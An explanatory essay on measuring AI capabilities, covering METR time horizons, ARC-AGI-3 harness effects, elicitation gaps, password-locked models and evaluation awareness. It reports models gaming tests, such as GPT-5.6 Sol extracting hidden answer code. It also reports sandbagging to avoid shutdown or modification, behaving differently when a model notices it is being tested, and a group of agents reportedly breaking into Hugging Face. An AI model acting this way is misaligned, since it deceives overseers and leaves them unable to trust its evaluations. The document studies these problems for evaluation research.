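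A model's estimated horizon can also fall when the model passes more tasks. METR estimated a 50% horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. When METR changed the data so that the model passed every task shorter than 15 minutes, the estimate fell to 9 hours. The failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, so it reached 50% at a longer task length. The same change nearly doubled the 80% horizon, to more than two hours.

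Leaving out the tasks that METR had published cut the 12-hour estimate to about seven hours. METR thinks this happened because the model was good at a handful of those tasks, which were about optimising software. Contamination could also cause such a drop, but Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the published tasks.

Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's confidence interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks, and there were too few failures in the data to set an upper limit. The method has been steadier for models with shorter time horizons. When METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models in January with a larger set of tasks, most of the new figures fell within the earlier intervals.

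By May 2026 METR was warning that figures above 16 hours were unreliable. It published its next update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), on 20 November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer tasks. Faisal's *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (2026) reports second-hand that models such as GPT-6 Astra can now complete tasks that take a person about a working week.

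### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the result depended mainly on how METR graded cheating. METR (2026) defines cheating as exploiting a fault in the test environment or using a method the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested with the same scaffold.

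| How METR treated the cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures (the standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | – |

The three figures come from the same outputs but are evidence for different claims. The lowest figure is an estimate of how well the model completes tasks within the rules, given METR's instructions. It may underestimate what the model could do within the rules, because the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if it hadn't cheated on them. METR believes the prompt and the wording of the task can affect how often a model cheats.

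Discarding the cheating attempts is closest to Harding and Sharadin's procedure, which ignores every output that is not an attempt at the task. Stealing the answer to a programming problem is not an attempt to program. But discarding these attempts left METR with no data on several of its most informative long tasks. The upper end of the interval, 11,400 hours, is more than five years of full-time work. The remaining tasks may also be a biased sample, because a model might cheat most on tasks it finds hard.

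The highest figure shows how often the model could get a passing grade by any means. It is a poor measure of programming ability, but finding and exploiting faults in a test environment also takes skill, which people who run secure computer systems would want to know about.

METR does not consider any of the three figures a robust measurement. It based its conclusion that the model was not far ahead of others partly on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied, so the time horizon test contributed little to it. OpenAI had the right to review METR's post before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions.

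### What a run of failures can show

Suppose a tester gives a model 100 independent attempts at a task and it fails every time. If its true success rate is p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still plausible, the tester sets this chance to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking natural logarithms of both sides of (1 − p)^n = 0.05 gives n × log(1 − p) ≈ −3.0. When p is small, log(1 − p) is close to −p, so p is about 3/n. No successes in 100 attempts therefore means, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at most about 3%.

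A rate below 3% can still matter to someone who can try many times.

| True success rate | Chance of no success in 100 attempts | Chance of at least one success in 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 5% | Almost 100% |
| 1% | 37% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 90% | 63% |

A model that succeeds in 1% of attempts would still fail every attempt in more than a third of 100-attempt tests. That success rate could be very useful to a mathematician with a proof checker, but almost useless to a burglar whose first failure sets off the alarm. To show with 95% confidence that the success rate is below 0.1%, a tester would need about 3,000 failures in a row.

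The calculation requires independent attempts, but repeated attempts at one task provide independent evidence only about that task. GPT-5 failed every attempt at about a third of the tasks near its time horizon, so a tester who chose only one of those could have seen it fail 100 times and learned little about the other tasks. If a model fails all ten attempts at each of ten tasks, the tester has 100 results but has sampled only ten tasks, and the model might still be able to solve about a quarter of the larger set they came from.

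The limit also applies only to the model, prompt, scaffold, time limit and grading used in the test. A hundred failures with one prompt do not show how often the model would succeed with better elicitation, or whether it is sandbagging.

Faulty grading further reduces what this upper limit shows about capability. If o3 had failed the "get_annotation" problem in all 64 of its runs, the 3/n rule would put its chance of passing the tests below 5%. But it might have fixed the fault every time and failed only because it gave the function a different name from the one the tests require.

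### One model at 62.7% and 99.9%

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, shows how much test conditions can matter. It consists of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so a player has to work out the rules and the goal by trying things. The score compares the number of actions a model takes with the number people needed.

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the official version of ARC-AGI-3, although it had beaten commercial video games. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) attributes the low score to the scaffold, which deleted the model's private reasoning after every action. The model could see a record of its moves and brief notes, but not the plans behind them, so it had to work out the game again each time. As the record grew, the scaffold also dropped the oldest part. When OpenAI changed both settings so that the model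 kept its reasoning and summarised old material, the model's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%.

OpenAI has an interest in higher scores, but ARC Prize later ran a similar comparison. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives results for two scaffolds, which it calls harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. With the Provider Adapter, it can use the memory features its developer designed for it. ARC Prize also varied the reasoning effort, a setting for how much the model reasons before acting.

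| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

The two well-known scores, 62.7% and 99.9%, come from runs at different effort settings. When both runs use high effort, the gap is wider, from 54.8% to 99.9%. The run that scored 99.9% cost about $19,000, while the one that scored 62.7% cost about $26,000, so extra spending does not explain the gap.

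Many reports compare Astra's score of 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* notes that Astra's score came from the Provider Adapter and Sol's from the Standard harness, and that TNW's own coverage had made the same comparison. On the Standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large improvement over Sol's 7.8%.

Astra's two scores measure what it does under different conditions, so neither is the true one. ARC Prize uses the Standard harness to compare models on equal terms and the Provider Adapter to measure how well a model does with its developer's own tools. For a company that plans to use Astra with those tools, the Provider Adapter score is more relevant. Anyone who tested Astra only with the Standard harness and concluded that it could not solve the games it left unsolved would have been wrong about almost all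 of them.

Astra's results also depend on whether it can reason in writing before it answers. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* tested it without written reasoning and put its 50% horizon at roughly 15 to 40 minutes. That figure comes from different tasks than METR's, so the two are not directly comparable.

### Skills that tests measure well

Inference from test scores works best when answers can be checked, tasks are short and the tester can run many independent trials, as with adding three-digit numbers. A tester can generate 1,000 new sums at random, so memorising a list of likely questions would help little, and a calculator can grade the answers perfectly. If the model makes no mistakes, the 3/n rule puts its error rate on such sums below about 0.3%.

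Long tasks make each of these harder to achieve. A tester who wants human times for a week-long task has to pay people for a week, and some of them will fail. METR does not report a 99% horizon even for today's models, because measuring one would require many more very short tasks, and a few broken ones could spoil the result. *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?* adds that people may not reach even 50% reliability on long, difficult tasks, so a model below that level might still be as good as a person.

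Work without a checkable answer is even harder to test, but leaving it out makes a benchmark less representative. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that METR's tasks are too unlike real work for its graph to show whether AI will replace workers. METR itself lists many of the differences, including that its tasks are scored automatically and don't involve working with other people. It also found that models did substantially worse when people graded their work as a whole than when automatic tests did. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* makes a similar argument from data on how OpenAI and Google staff use AI, concluding that the tasks models can handle in real work are much shorter than benchmarks suggest.

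METR's November update included some tasks that depend on judgement. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both results depend on whose judgement METR used as the standard. A model that scores an argument differently from the experts may have poor judgement, or it may have detected something they missed. Giving it more arguments to score would show how often it disagrees with them, but not whether the model or the experts are right.

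## Capabilities that testing has not drawn out

When ARC Prize let GPT-6 Astra use its developer's memory features, the model solved almost all of the ARC-AGI-3 games that it had failed without them. The elicitation gap is the difference between a model's score in a particular test and the score it would get under the best conditions that the tester is willing to allow:

elicitation gap = best score under any allowed conditions − score in the test

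Nobody can try every condition, so a tester can show only that the gap is at least a certain size.

Some prompts supply the skill being tested, so the tester has to decide which prompts to allow. Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024), in *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, would allow a prompt that asks a model to translate like a professional, but not one that contains a French–English dictionary. This rule suits a study of what a model can do by itself, but a tester worried about misuse would have to allow the dictionary, since anyone could paste one in.

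### Wording and worked examples

Small changes in a prompt's wording can determine whether a model shows a capability. In *Latent Introspection*, Pearson-Vogel, Vanek and colleagues (2026) tested whether an open language model, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, could detect a change to its own hidden states. While the model processed the start of a conversation, they added a pattern of numbers associated with a concept such as death or music. They then stopped adding the pattern and asked the model whether it detected an injected thought. They made 24 prompts by combining four ways of describing the change with six choices of background text.

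The model was right 50% of the time with one prompt, no better than guessing, and 84% of the time with another. The better prompt contained a question only about whether some concept seemed "particularly salient", along with a long passage of meaningless filler, which few testers would have thought to try. A document explaining how a model could detect such a change raised accuracy on the most literal version of the question from 50% to 70%, but in a larger model, Llama-3.3-70B, the same document lowered accuracy from 75% to 38%. Giving two models the same prompt therefore doesn't guarantee a fair comparison, because the prompt may suit only one of them.

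Worked examples in the prompt often help a model, but a few may not be enough if the task depends on unfamiliar definitions. *Structured but Silent* (Choo, Song and colleagues, 2026) reports that four small open models classified only 54% to 69% of new requests correctly, even after they were given an explanation of a new classification scheme and four solved examples. A tester has to run the same questions with and without the examples to find out how much they contribute.

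### Time to reason and repeated attempts

Many tests stop a model after a fixed number of tokens, even if it is still making progress. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) measured the effect of this limit on six models that Anthropic and OpenAI released between May 2025 and March 2026. They raised the limit well above the usual level and let each model submit up to 999 answers to a task. They told the model whether each answer was correct in half of the runs, and only that it had been saved in the other half.

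| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | New limit (tokens) | Gain from the higher limit | Gain from repeated answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 points | 17.3 points |
| FrontierMath (mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 points | 6.4 points |
| TerminalBench (work on a computer's command line) | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 points | 10.4 points |
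| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 points | 14.4 points |
| HealthBench (medicine) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 points | 14.2 points |

The two gains overlap because repeated answers use up tokens, so they should not be added. The FrontierMath figure comes from only 12 problems and has a margin of error of 11 points either way. TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro gained little from the higher limit, perhaps because their usual limits were already high.

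On FrontierMath, the two oldest models stopped improving sooner than most of the newer ones as the limit rose. A test with a low limit can therefore understate the capabilities of newer models more than those of older ones, and make progress look slower than it was.

McFadyen and colleagues counted a run as a success if any of its answers was right, even when the model could not tell which one. When they counted only the first or last answer, scores fell on most benchmarks. On HealthBench, models often reached a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one. A patient asking for medical advice benefits less from repeated attempts than someone who can check the answers, such as a programmer with a set of tests.

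Telling a model whether its answer was right made the most difference on Humanity's Last Exam, where repeated attempts raised the score by 25.2 points with this feedback and 9.3 points without it. Some of the extra gain may come from the model ruling out wrong guesses, although the researchers removed the multiple-choice questions.

### Tools and scaffold

A model with a calculator or a file of saved notes can complete tasks it would fail without them. *Harness Engineering* (2026) reports an experiment by Lin and colleagues, who measured how much each part of a scaffold contributed to a model's score. Tools added 3.3 percentage points, long-term memory added 5.6, and middleware, the software that connects the parts, added 2.2. Changing only the standing instructions lowered the score by 2.3 points.

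A more complex scaffold does not always help. Mini-SWE-Agent, a deliberately simple scaffold, reportedly reaches about 74% on SWE-bench Verified. *Harness Engineering* suggests that success rises with scaffold complexity and then levels off, but offers this as a hypothesis for others to test.

Comparisons between models are also unfair when the models use different scaffolds, as in the reports that compare GPT-6 Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (2026) raises this objection to published comparisons in general. It also notes that METR treats its own time horizons as reasonable lower bounds, because better elicitation can make a very large difference.

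### Test conditions in academic papers

A reader can allow for weak test conditions only if the researchers describe them. In *Frontier Lag*, Gringras and Salahshoor (2026) examined how often academic papers describe their test conditions. They used a language model to search about 112,000 records and found 18,574 papers, many in medicine, that tested language models.

Some models can reason at length before answering, and users can often switch this on or off. Among the full papers that tested such models, only 21% (111 of 524) said whether reasoning was on, and only 2.2% of abstracts did. About half of all the abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general, so someone who reads that AI fails at diagnosis may never learn that the researchers tested one small model with reasoning off.

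Gringras and Salahshoor also found that papers tend to test models that others have surpassed. They compared models on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks. The best model in the median paper scored 10.45 points below the best one available at the time, which is about 1.3 times the difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. The gap between tested and available models was growing by about four points a year.

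The size of the gap depends heavily on when the tests were run, which most papers do not say. Gringras and Salahshoor assumed that testing for those papers took place 180 days before publication. The median gap was only 3.52 points among the 746 papers that gave a usable date.

Applying a correct result about GPT-4 to GPT-6 is a mistake, but testing the older model is not a failure of elicitation. Unreported settings do raise a question about elicitation, because the same model might have succeeded with other settings. Gringras and Salahshoor did not repeat any of the evaluations, so they do not show that any paper's conclusion was wrong. They expected papers with negative conclusions to use weaker models than papers with positive ones, but found no clear difference.

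Several mildly poor conditions could add up to a large gap. If nine conditions each preserved 90% of a model's performance and acted independently, the model would keep

0.9⁹ = 39%

of it. Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate this with SWE-bench Verified, where nine steps reduce a score of 80.8% to 9.9%. However, they estimated six of the steps from related comparisons, and some steps also replaced the model with an older or different one. The example shows how losses could multiply, but it doesn't measure the elicitation gap of any one model.

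### Models that need a password

Further training can also elicit a capability. To test how well this works, researchers need a model that they know has a capability ordinary prompts do not elicit. Greenblatt and colleagues made such models by training small open models to give good answers when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the good answers without the password.

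For tasks with long answers, such as writing a program or solving a mathematics problem, training on a single good solution was often enough to recover most of the locked performance. Recovering it on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, took a few hundred examples. Greenblatt and colleagues suggest that a full solution gives the model more information than a single-letter answer and is harder to memorise.

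The quality of the examples mattered. When they came from Llama 7B, a weaker model, the locked model outperformed Llama 7B but often stayed well below its own performance with the password. This is a problem when testing a model more skilled than the people or models available to write examples.

Testers who cannot write good answers may still recognise them. Greenblatt and colleagues trained the locked models with reinforcement learning, rewarding them for correct answers. This recovered most of the skill at programming and at explaining faults in code. It worked less well for mathematics, because the locked models so rarely gave a correct answer that there was little to reward.

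A password lock added to a finished model might be unusually easy to remove, so Greenblatt and colleagues trained some very small models with the lock from the start, on a simple task with numbers. Unlocking these took two to four times as many examples, but the total was still small. The researchers also warn that a password is a much simpler condition than whatever prevents a capability from appearing in an ordinary model.

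Researchers still use password-locked models, including to study models that underperform on purpose. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* (2026) adds a version in which training also makes the hidden states differ when the password is missing. The researchers expect this to make the lock harder to break. They recover part of the locked skill without the password, examples, or training by writing the opening words of the model's answer and letting the model continue.

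### Whether training reveals a skill or creates it

Greenblatt and colleagues knew their models had the skill because they had trained them to use it when given the password. With an ordinary model, a higher score after further training could mean that the training revealed a capability or created one.

The number of examples a model needs can help indicate whether training created a skill or drew out an existing one. One solved problem could not teach a model to program, so a large improvement after one example suggests that the model could already program. But needing many examples does not show that training created the skill. On MMLU, the locked model already had the knowledge and still needed hundreds of examples.

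A better measure is how much the model could have learned from the examples. Each MMLU question has four options, so its answer carries at most two bits of information. Three hundred answers carry at most 600 bits, about as much as 75 characters of plain text. The questions contain information too, but Greenblatt and colleagues measured the improvement on other questions, so most of the knowledge needed to answer those must have been in the model already.

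Another test is to train the model on examples from an unrelated subject. Greenblatt and colleagues locked one model's skill at both programming and mathematics, then trained it on examples from only one of them. Its performance recovered in the other subject too. A few programs are unlikely to have taught the model mathematics, so the training probably removed something that was blocking both skills.

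This test is informative only when it succeeds. Examples from subjects that the researchers had not locked did little to unlock skills in the locked subjects, even though those skills were certainly there.

In two of the four main tasks, even training the locked model on the weak model's answers slightly raised its score. The locked model was already imitating those answers, so they could hardly have taught it to do better. The result surprised Greenblatt and colleagues, and it suggests that almost any further training can disturb such a lock.

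A tester could also give the same training to a model that lacks the skill. Suppose ten examples raise the tested model's score from 10% to 70%, but the other model's only from 10% to 15%. Most of the tested model's improvement then probably came from what it could already do. However, a suitable comparison model is hard to find. A smaller model may lack the skill but also learn more slowly from any examples, which would lead the tester to overestimate what the tested model could already do.

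Whether a model already has a capability is sometimes a matter of degree. A model might know the chemistry needed for a task and how to write clear instructions, but never have combined the two. Ten examples might teach it to combine them without teaching it any chemistry.

For someone deciding whether to publish a model's parameters, the cost of further training matters more than whether that training reveals a dangerous skill or creates it. Anyone who downloads the parameters can train the model, so a skill that takes ten examples to produce is almost as available as one that a prompt can elicit.

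### Information that does not reach the answer

Gekhman and colleagues, whose probe sometimes picked out a right answer that a model had not produced in 1,000 attempts, also measured how much factual knowledge stays hidden in this way. They paired every right answer to a question with every wrong one and calculated

K = pairs in which the right answer scores higher / all pairs

One question asked which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58. There were two right answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses", and four wrong ones, which gives eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's own probabilities ranked three of the eight pairs correctly, so K was 0.375. K rose to 0.625 when the researchers instead asked the model whether each answer was true, and the probe ranked all eight pairs correctly.

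Across three models and four kinds of fact, the probe's K was on average 40% higher than the best K from the models' probabilities. The advantage depended heavily on the model, at 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

The practical benefit was smaller. When Gekhman and colleagues used the probe to choose among 1,000 sampled answers, average accuracy rose from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if the right answer had always been among the choices.

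A probe can also succeed for reasons that have little to do with the model's knowledge. In the Volvo example, both right answers share a word with the question and none of the wrong ones do, so ranking answers by shared words would have ordered all eight pairs correctly. That method would not help with most questions about authors or spouses, but the example shows why researchers should compare a probe with a classifier given only the text. Gekhman and colleagues also used a language model to mark the answers, and one marking error can decide whether a ranking counts as perfect. They tested only small models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters.

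Choo and colleagues compared their probes with classifiers that read only the text. Their scheme sorts requests to an AI assistant by whether the assistant needs outside information, whether it must process it, and whether it must change something, such as a booking. The probes read each model's hidden states before the model began its answer.

| Method | All three labels correct, ordinary requests | All three labels correct, misleading requests |
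|---|---|---|
| Probes on hidden states | 92.5–94.8% | 58.2–62.3% |
| Classifiers that read only the text | 83.3–86.0% | 35.9–38.6% |
| Asking the model, with four solved examples | 54.4–69.5% | – |

On ordinary requests, the text-only classifiers came within about 12 points of the probes, so most of the probes' success did not require access to the model's hidden states. The misleading requests are better evidence that the hidden states contain more than those classifiers pick up from the text. In one, a report titled "Current Stock" lists 44 cables, and the user asks how many cables it lists. The title suggests that the assistant should look up the latest figures, but the request already contains the answer.

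The comparison between probes and answers is less fair, because the probes learned the scheme from 1,600 labelled requests and the models were given only four. For Llama 3.1 8B, one of the models, the gap was largest on whether a request needed outside information (97.3% accuracy for the probe and 78.8% for the model). The model's answers were almost as accurate as the probe on whether the request required a change (98.0% against 99.2%). The model may have had trouble with the scheme's definitions, and Choo and colleagues accept that other prompts or further training might close the gap.

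The experiment with injected concepts found a signal that grew inside the network and then faded. The Qwen model computes its hidden states in 64 successive layers. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues applied the model's final step to the hidden states of earlier layers, which shows roughly what the model would answer if it stopped there. When they had injected a concept, the probability of "yes" came close to 100% in layers 58 to 62, then dropped sharply in the last two or three layers.

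With the most literal question and no background document, the final probability of "yes" was 0.3% after an injection and 0.2% without one. Someone who could see only the model's answers would need about 40,000 from each condition to have a good chance of detecting this difference. With the document about how models might detect such changes, the probability was 39.9% after an injection and 0.8% without one. The capability therefore affected the output even with the original prompt, but too weakly to be found by reading ordinary answers.

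The model's internal signals also carried some information about which of nine concepts the researchers had injected. With the best prompt, these signals identified "programming" 99.9% of the time and "death" 89% of the time, but never "cats" or "bread". The injection therefore probably didn't just disturb the model in some general way. Random patterns of the same strength also had almost no effect on the answer.

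However, the injected pattern might have persisted in the hidden states without the model recognising it as a change. Pearson-Vogel and colleagues accept that their evidence does not rule this out. Their results with two larger models were mixed.

Researchers may be able to read a signal that the model does not use. Someone standing by a road can estimate a car's speed from the sound of its tyres, but nothing in the car uses that sound. To show that a model uses a signal, researchers have to change the signal and see whether the model's behaviour changes too. Choo and colleagues did not do this, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues did not identify or alter the mechanism behind the late drop.

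Pearson-Vogel and colleagues cite a related experiment on another model, Gemma3-27B, in which Macar and colleagues (2026) removed a pattern associated with refusing requests. The model then detected 63.8% of injections, up from 10.8%, but its false alarm rate also rose, from 0% to 7.3%. This suggests that some of the information was available to the model, but its trained habit of refusing kept it out of the answers.

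### Rare behaviour, long runs and groups of agents

Some capabilities may not appear in tests because the tests are too small. If a model finds a way around a security control once in every million tasks, a test of 1,000 tasks will almost certainly miss it. By the 3/n rule, finding no cases in that test would show only that the rate is probably no higher than about 0.3%. If customers gave the model 100 million similar tasks, it would get around the control about 100 times.

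The length of each attempt can matter as much as the number of attempts. McFadyen and colleagues also examined results from 71 cybersecurity puzzles, on which all ten models were still improving when they reached the limit of 50 million tokens. In a simulated attack with 32 steps, three of five models were still improving at 100 million tokens. We can't tell from these results how far the models would have got with more tokens. The result may also depend on how the tokens are divided. Spreading them over separate attempts helped most with self-contained questions and least with tasks where each action changes what the model has to work with next.

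Testing one agent at a time can also miss what a group would do. If each of 1,000 agents had an independent 0.1% chance of finding a flaw in a system, the chance that at least one would find it would be 63%, the same as for 1,000 independent attempts by one agent. If the agents could exchange messages, all of them could then use the flaw. Copies of the same model tend to make the same mistakes, so the chance might be much lower. But this calculation also leaves out agents' ability to divide up work or check one another's results. According to METR's investigation, a large group of OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity test worked together in July 2026 to break into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

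To learn what agents can do together, a tester has to run them as a group, because testing each agent alone shows only what it can do individually. The group needs the same means of communication as it would have in use, and it needs to run for about as long. Even then, a behaviour that occurs once in a million tasks may first appear in the records of ordinary use, which cover far more tasks than any test.

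## Capabilities that a model withholds or an evaluator cannot recognise

Better prompts, longer runs and larger tests can reveal a capability if nothing in the model works against them. They may not work on a sandbagging model, which underperforms on purpose. Testers would have trouble noticing the sandbagging, because a weak model would also fail the tests.

A model that sandbags, or withholds a capability, only in tests must respond to some difference between tests and ordinary use. Evaluation awareness means that a model registers, in its hidden states or its writing, that someone is testing it. An aware model may not sandbag, just as students usually try harder when they know they are sitting an exam. A model can also sandbag without this awareness, for example by answering all questions about dangerous chemistry badly.

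### Instructed, trained and spontaneous sandbagging

In 2024 Teun van der Weij and colleagues showed that leading models could do badly on questions about dangerous subjects while doing as well as usual on others. They also trained models to roughly match a weaker model's pattern of good and bad scores. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) points out that the models in this work were following instructions. One prompt told the model to answer wrongly if a correct answer might provide dangerous information. Obeying such a prompt shows that a model can underperform selectively, but not that it would do so without being told to.

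Later studies often give the model a motive to underperform as well as an order to do so. The prompt in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models* (2025) warns the model that it will be shut down if it seems too competent, and tells it to get as many answers wrong as possible. *Propensities Please* (2026) gives the model the goal of helping as many users as possible, says that a high score on a test of dangerous capabilities would lead to its modification, and tells it to underperform covertly. A low score under either prompt could come from the motive or from the order alone.

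Meinke and colleagues (2024) gave a model the goal of advancing mathematics and told it that it would not be deployed if it got more than half the questions right. It scored lower than it did without this warning, and wrote in its reasoning that it needed to underperform. In another version, they gave the models no goal, and Mahran reports that Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus still appear to have sandbagged to serve a goal they had acquired in training. This version is much closer to spontaneous sandbagging, although the researchers still supplied the incentive.

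Models do not always act on such incentives, even after writing that they will. In *In-Context Environments Induce Evaluation-Awareness in Language Models* (2026), models wrote in their reasoning that they would underperform on programming tasks, but then produced correct code.

The evidence that current models can withhold capabilities still comes mostly from tests that instruct them to do so. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra could sandbag undetected in tests that pushed it to. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, did not find Astra sabotaging safety research in tests where nobody asked it to. This is reassuring, but the tests would have given the same result if they had missed the sabotage.

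A capability can also be missing from tests even when the model has no motive to hide it. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) warn in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* that training meant to remove a dangerous skill may hide the skill without removing it. Training a model not to refuse requests may likewise lead it to give poor answers instead of refusing. A dishonest developer could also train a model to fail safety tests.

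### How often models notice that they are in a test

Developers measure evaluation awareness mainly by searching a model's written reasoning for remarks about being tested. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes one set of measurements that the company made using simulated versions of coding tasks its staff had given to models, and another that Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, made in its own test environments.

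| Model | Setting | Runs in which the reasoning showed evaluation awareness |
|---|---|---|
| Several models | Original coding tasks | 0.76% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Simulated coding tasks | 2.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Simulated coding tasks | 9.6% |
| GPT-5.5 | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 27.7% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, very high reasoning effort | 41.1% |
| GPT-6 Astra | Apollo's tests, maximum reasoning effort | 50.6% |

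The first row shows that models occasionally suspect a test during real work. Different models produced the runs, so comparing this row with the others does not show how realistic the simulation was. As a better check, OpenAI showed GPT-5.6 Sol pairs of runs, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It chose Astra's simulated run 42.6% of the time, fairly close to the 50% expected if the two were indistinguishable.

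Apollo had only three days to test Astra. Because Astra showed so much awareness of being evaluated, Apollo concluded that the model's low rate of misbehaviour was not substantial evidence about its alignment, meaning whether it pursues the aims its developers intend.

These figures leave out any awareness of being tested that a model does not put into words. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 showed less awareness in its written reasoning than Opus 4.5, but the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, quotes Anthropic's conclusion that the model could often distinguish tests from real use without saying so. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi reports that two of Anthropic's measures moved in opposite directions for that model, and that Anthropic was confident one of them was wrong. In June 2026 Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned being tested significantly more often than earlier models.

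Researchers can use probes to look for awareness that models do not express. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) trained probes on the hidden states of six models to distinguish test prompts from ordinary ones. In each model's best layer, the probe had an AUROC above 0.7. AUROC is the chance that the probe ranks a randomly chosen test prompt above a randomly chosen ordinary one, so guessing would score 0.5. A probe scoring a little above 0.7 would still make many mistakes, and a probe may rely on differences in subject or format that the model does not treat as signs of a test.

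None of these measurements shows that awareness changed the models' scores. To investigate its effect on misbehaviour in the simulated coding tasks, OpenAI compared runs with and without signs of awareness. Astra had 53% fewer serious incidents than GPT-5.6 Sol overall, and about 57% fewer on tasks where neither model showed awareness in writing. Expressed awareness therefore does not explain Astra's better behaviour, although unexpressed awareness still might.

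### Four shades of grey

In his October 2026 preprint, Mahran explains why withheld capabilities are hard to detect by considering which differences the model and the evaluator can perceive. A model that cannot tell two inputs apart must respond to both in the same way, and an evaluator who cannot tell two answers apart must give both the same mark.

Suppose the only possible inputs are four shades of grey, numbered from 1 (lightest) to 4 (darkest). The evaluator can only tell light from dark, so she sorts the shades into {1, 2} and {3, 4}, which mathematicians call a partition. In what Mahran calls the echo test, the evaluator sends the model a shade, and the model must send back one that looks the same to her.

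| Shade sent | Replies the evaluator accepts | Model that sees all four shades but hides it | Model that sees only light and dark | Model that confuses 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 or 2 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 3 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 (wrong) |
| 4 | 3 or 4 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A model can respond only to differences that it sees, though it may ignore some of them. The model that sees all four shades replies with 1 to any light shade and 4 to any dark one, and it passes every time with the same answers as a model that sees only light and dark. The model that confuses 2 and 3 must give both the same reply. A light reply is wrong for 3 and a dark reply is wrong for 2, so the model must fail once if the evaluator asks about both.

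Passing all four questions proves that a model can tell each light shade from each dark one. There are 15 ways to sort four items into groups, and only four of them never put a light shade with a dark one:

- {1, 2} and {3, 4}
- {1}, {2} and {3, 4}
- {1, 2}, {3} and {4}
- {1}, {2}, {3} and {4}

A pass rules out 11 of the 15 possibilities. The four that remain include perfect discrimination, so a pass sets a minimum on what the model can distinguish but no maximum. Repeating the questions would not narrow down those four.

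A second evaluator who could tell shade 1 from shade 2 might establish a higher minimum for a model's ability, but she would not detect a model that hides what it sees. If she sent shade 2 and received shade 1, she would mark the answer wrong whether the model was hiding what it saw or could see only light and dark.

The same reasoning applies to a strong model that imitates a weaker one. If the strong model can draw every distinction the weaker one draws, it has enough information to work out the weaker one's answer to every input. If it always gives that answer, their outputs are identical, and no evaluator can distinguish the two models by behaviour alone.

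That conclusion is nearly a tautology. Mahran's more useful result is that a tester who treats failure as a sign of sandbagging would wrongly accuse the model that confuses 2 and 3 and clear the one that withholds what it detects. The accused model can tell 1 from 2, so it is not weaker than the tester in every respect.

### What the theory assumes

The evaluator is certain to catch a weak model only if they try every input. This takes four questions in the example, but nobody can try every possible prompt. If the evaluator had left out shade 3, the model that confuses shades 2 and 3 would have passed.

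The theory also assumes that the model carries no memory from one question to the next and always gives the same answer to the same input. A model that replies at random can sometimes pass by luck. If it replies to 2 and 3 with a light shade with probability p, its chance of passing on both is at most

p × (1 − p) ≤ 1/4

If the evaluator asks about each shade three times and the replies are independent, the chance of passing all six questions is at most (1/4)³, or about 1.6%.

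Mahran proves that a rule for perfect imitation exists, but does not show that a real model could follow it. To imitate a weaker model perfectly, a stronger one would have to know which mistakes the weaker model makes on every kind of question and reproduce them.

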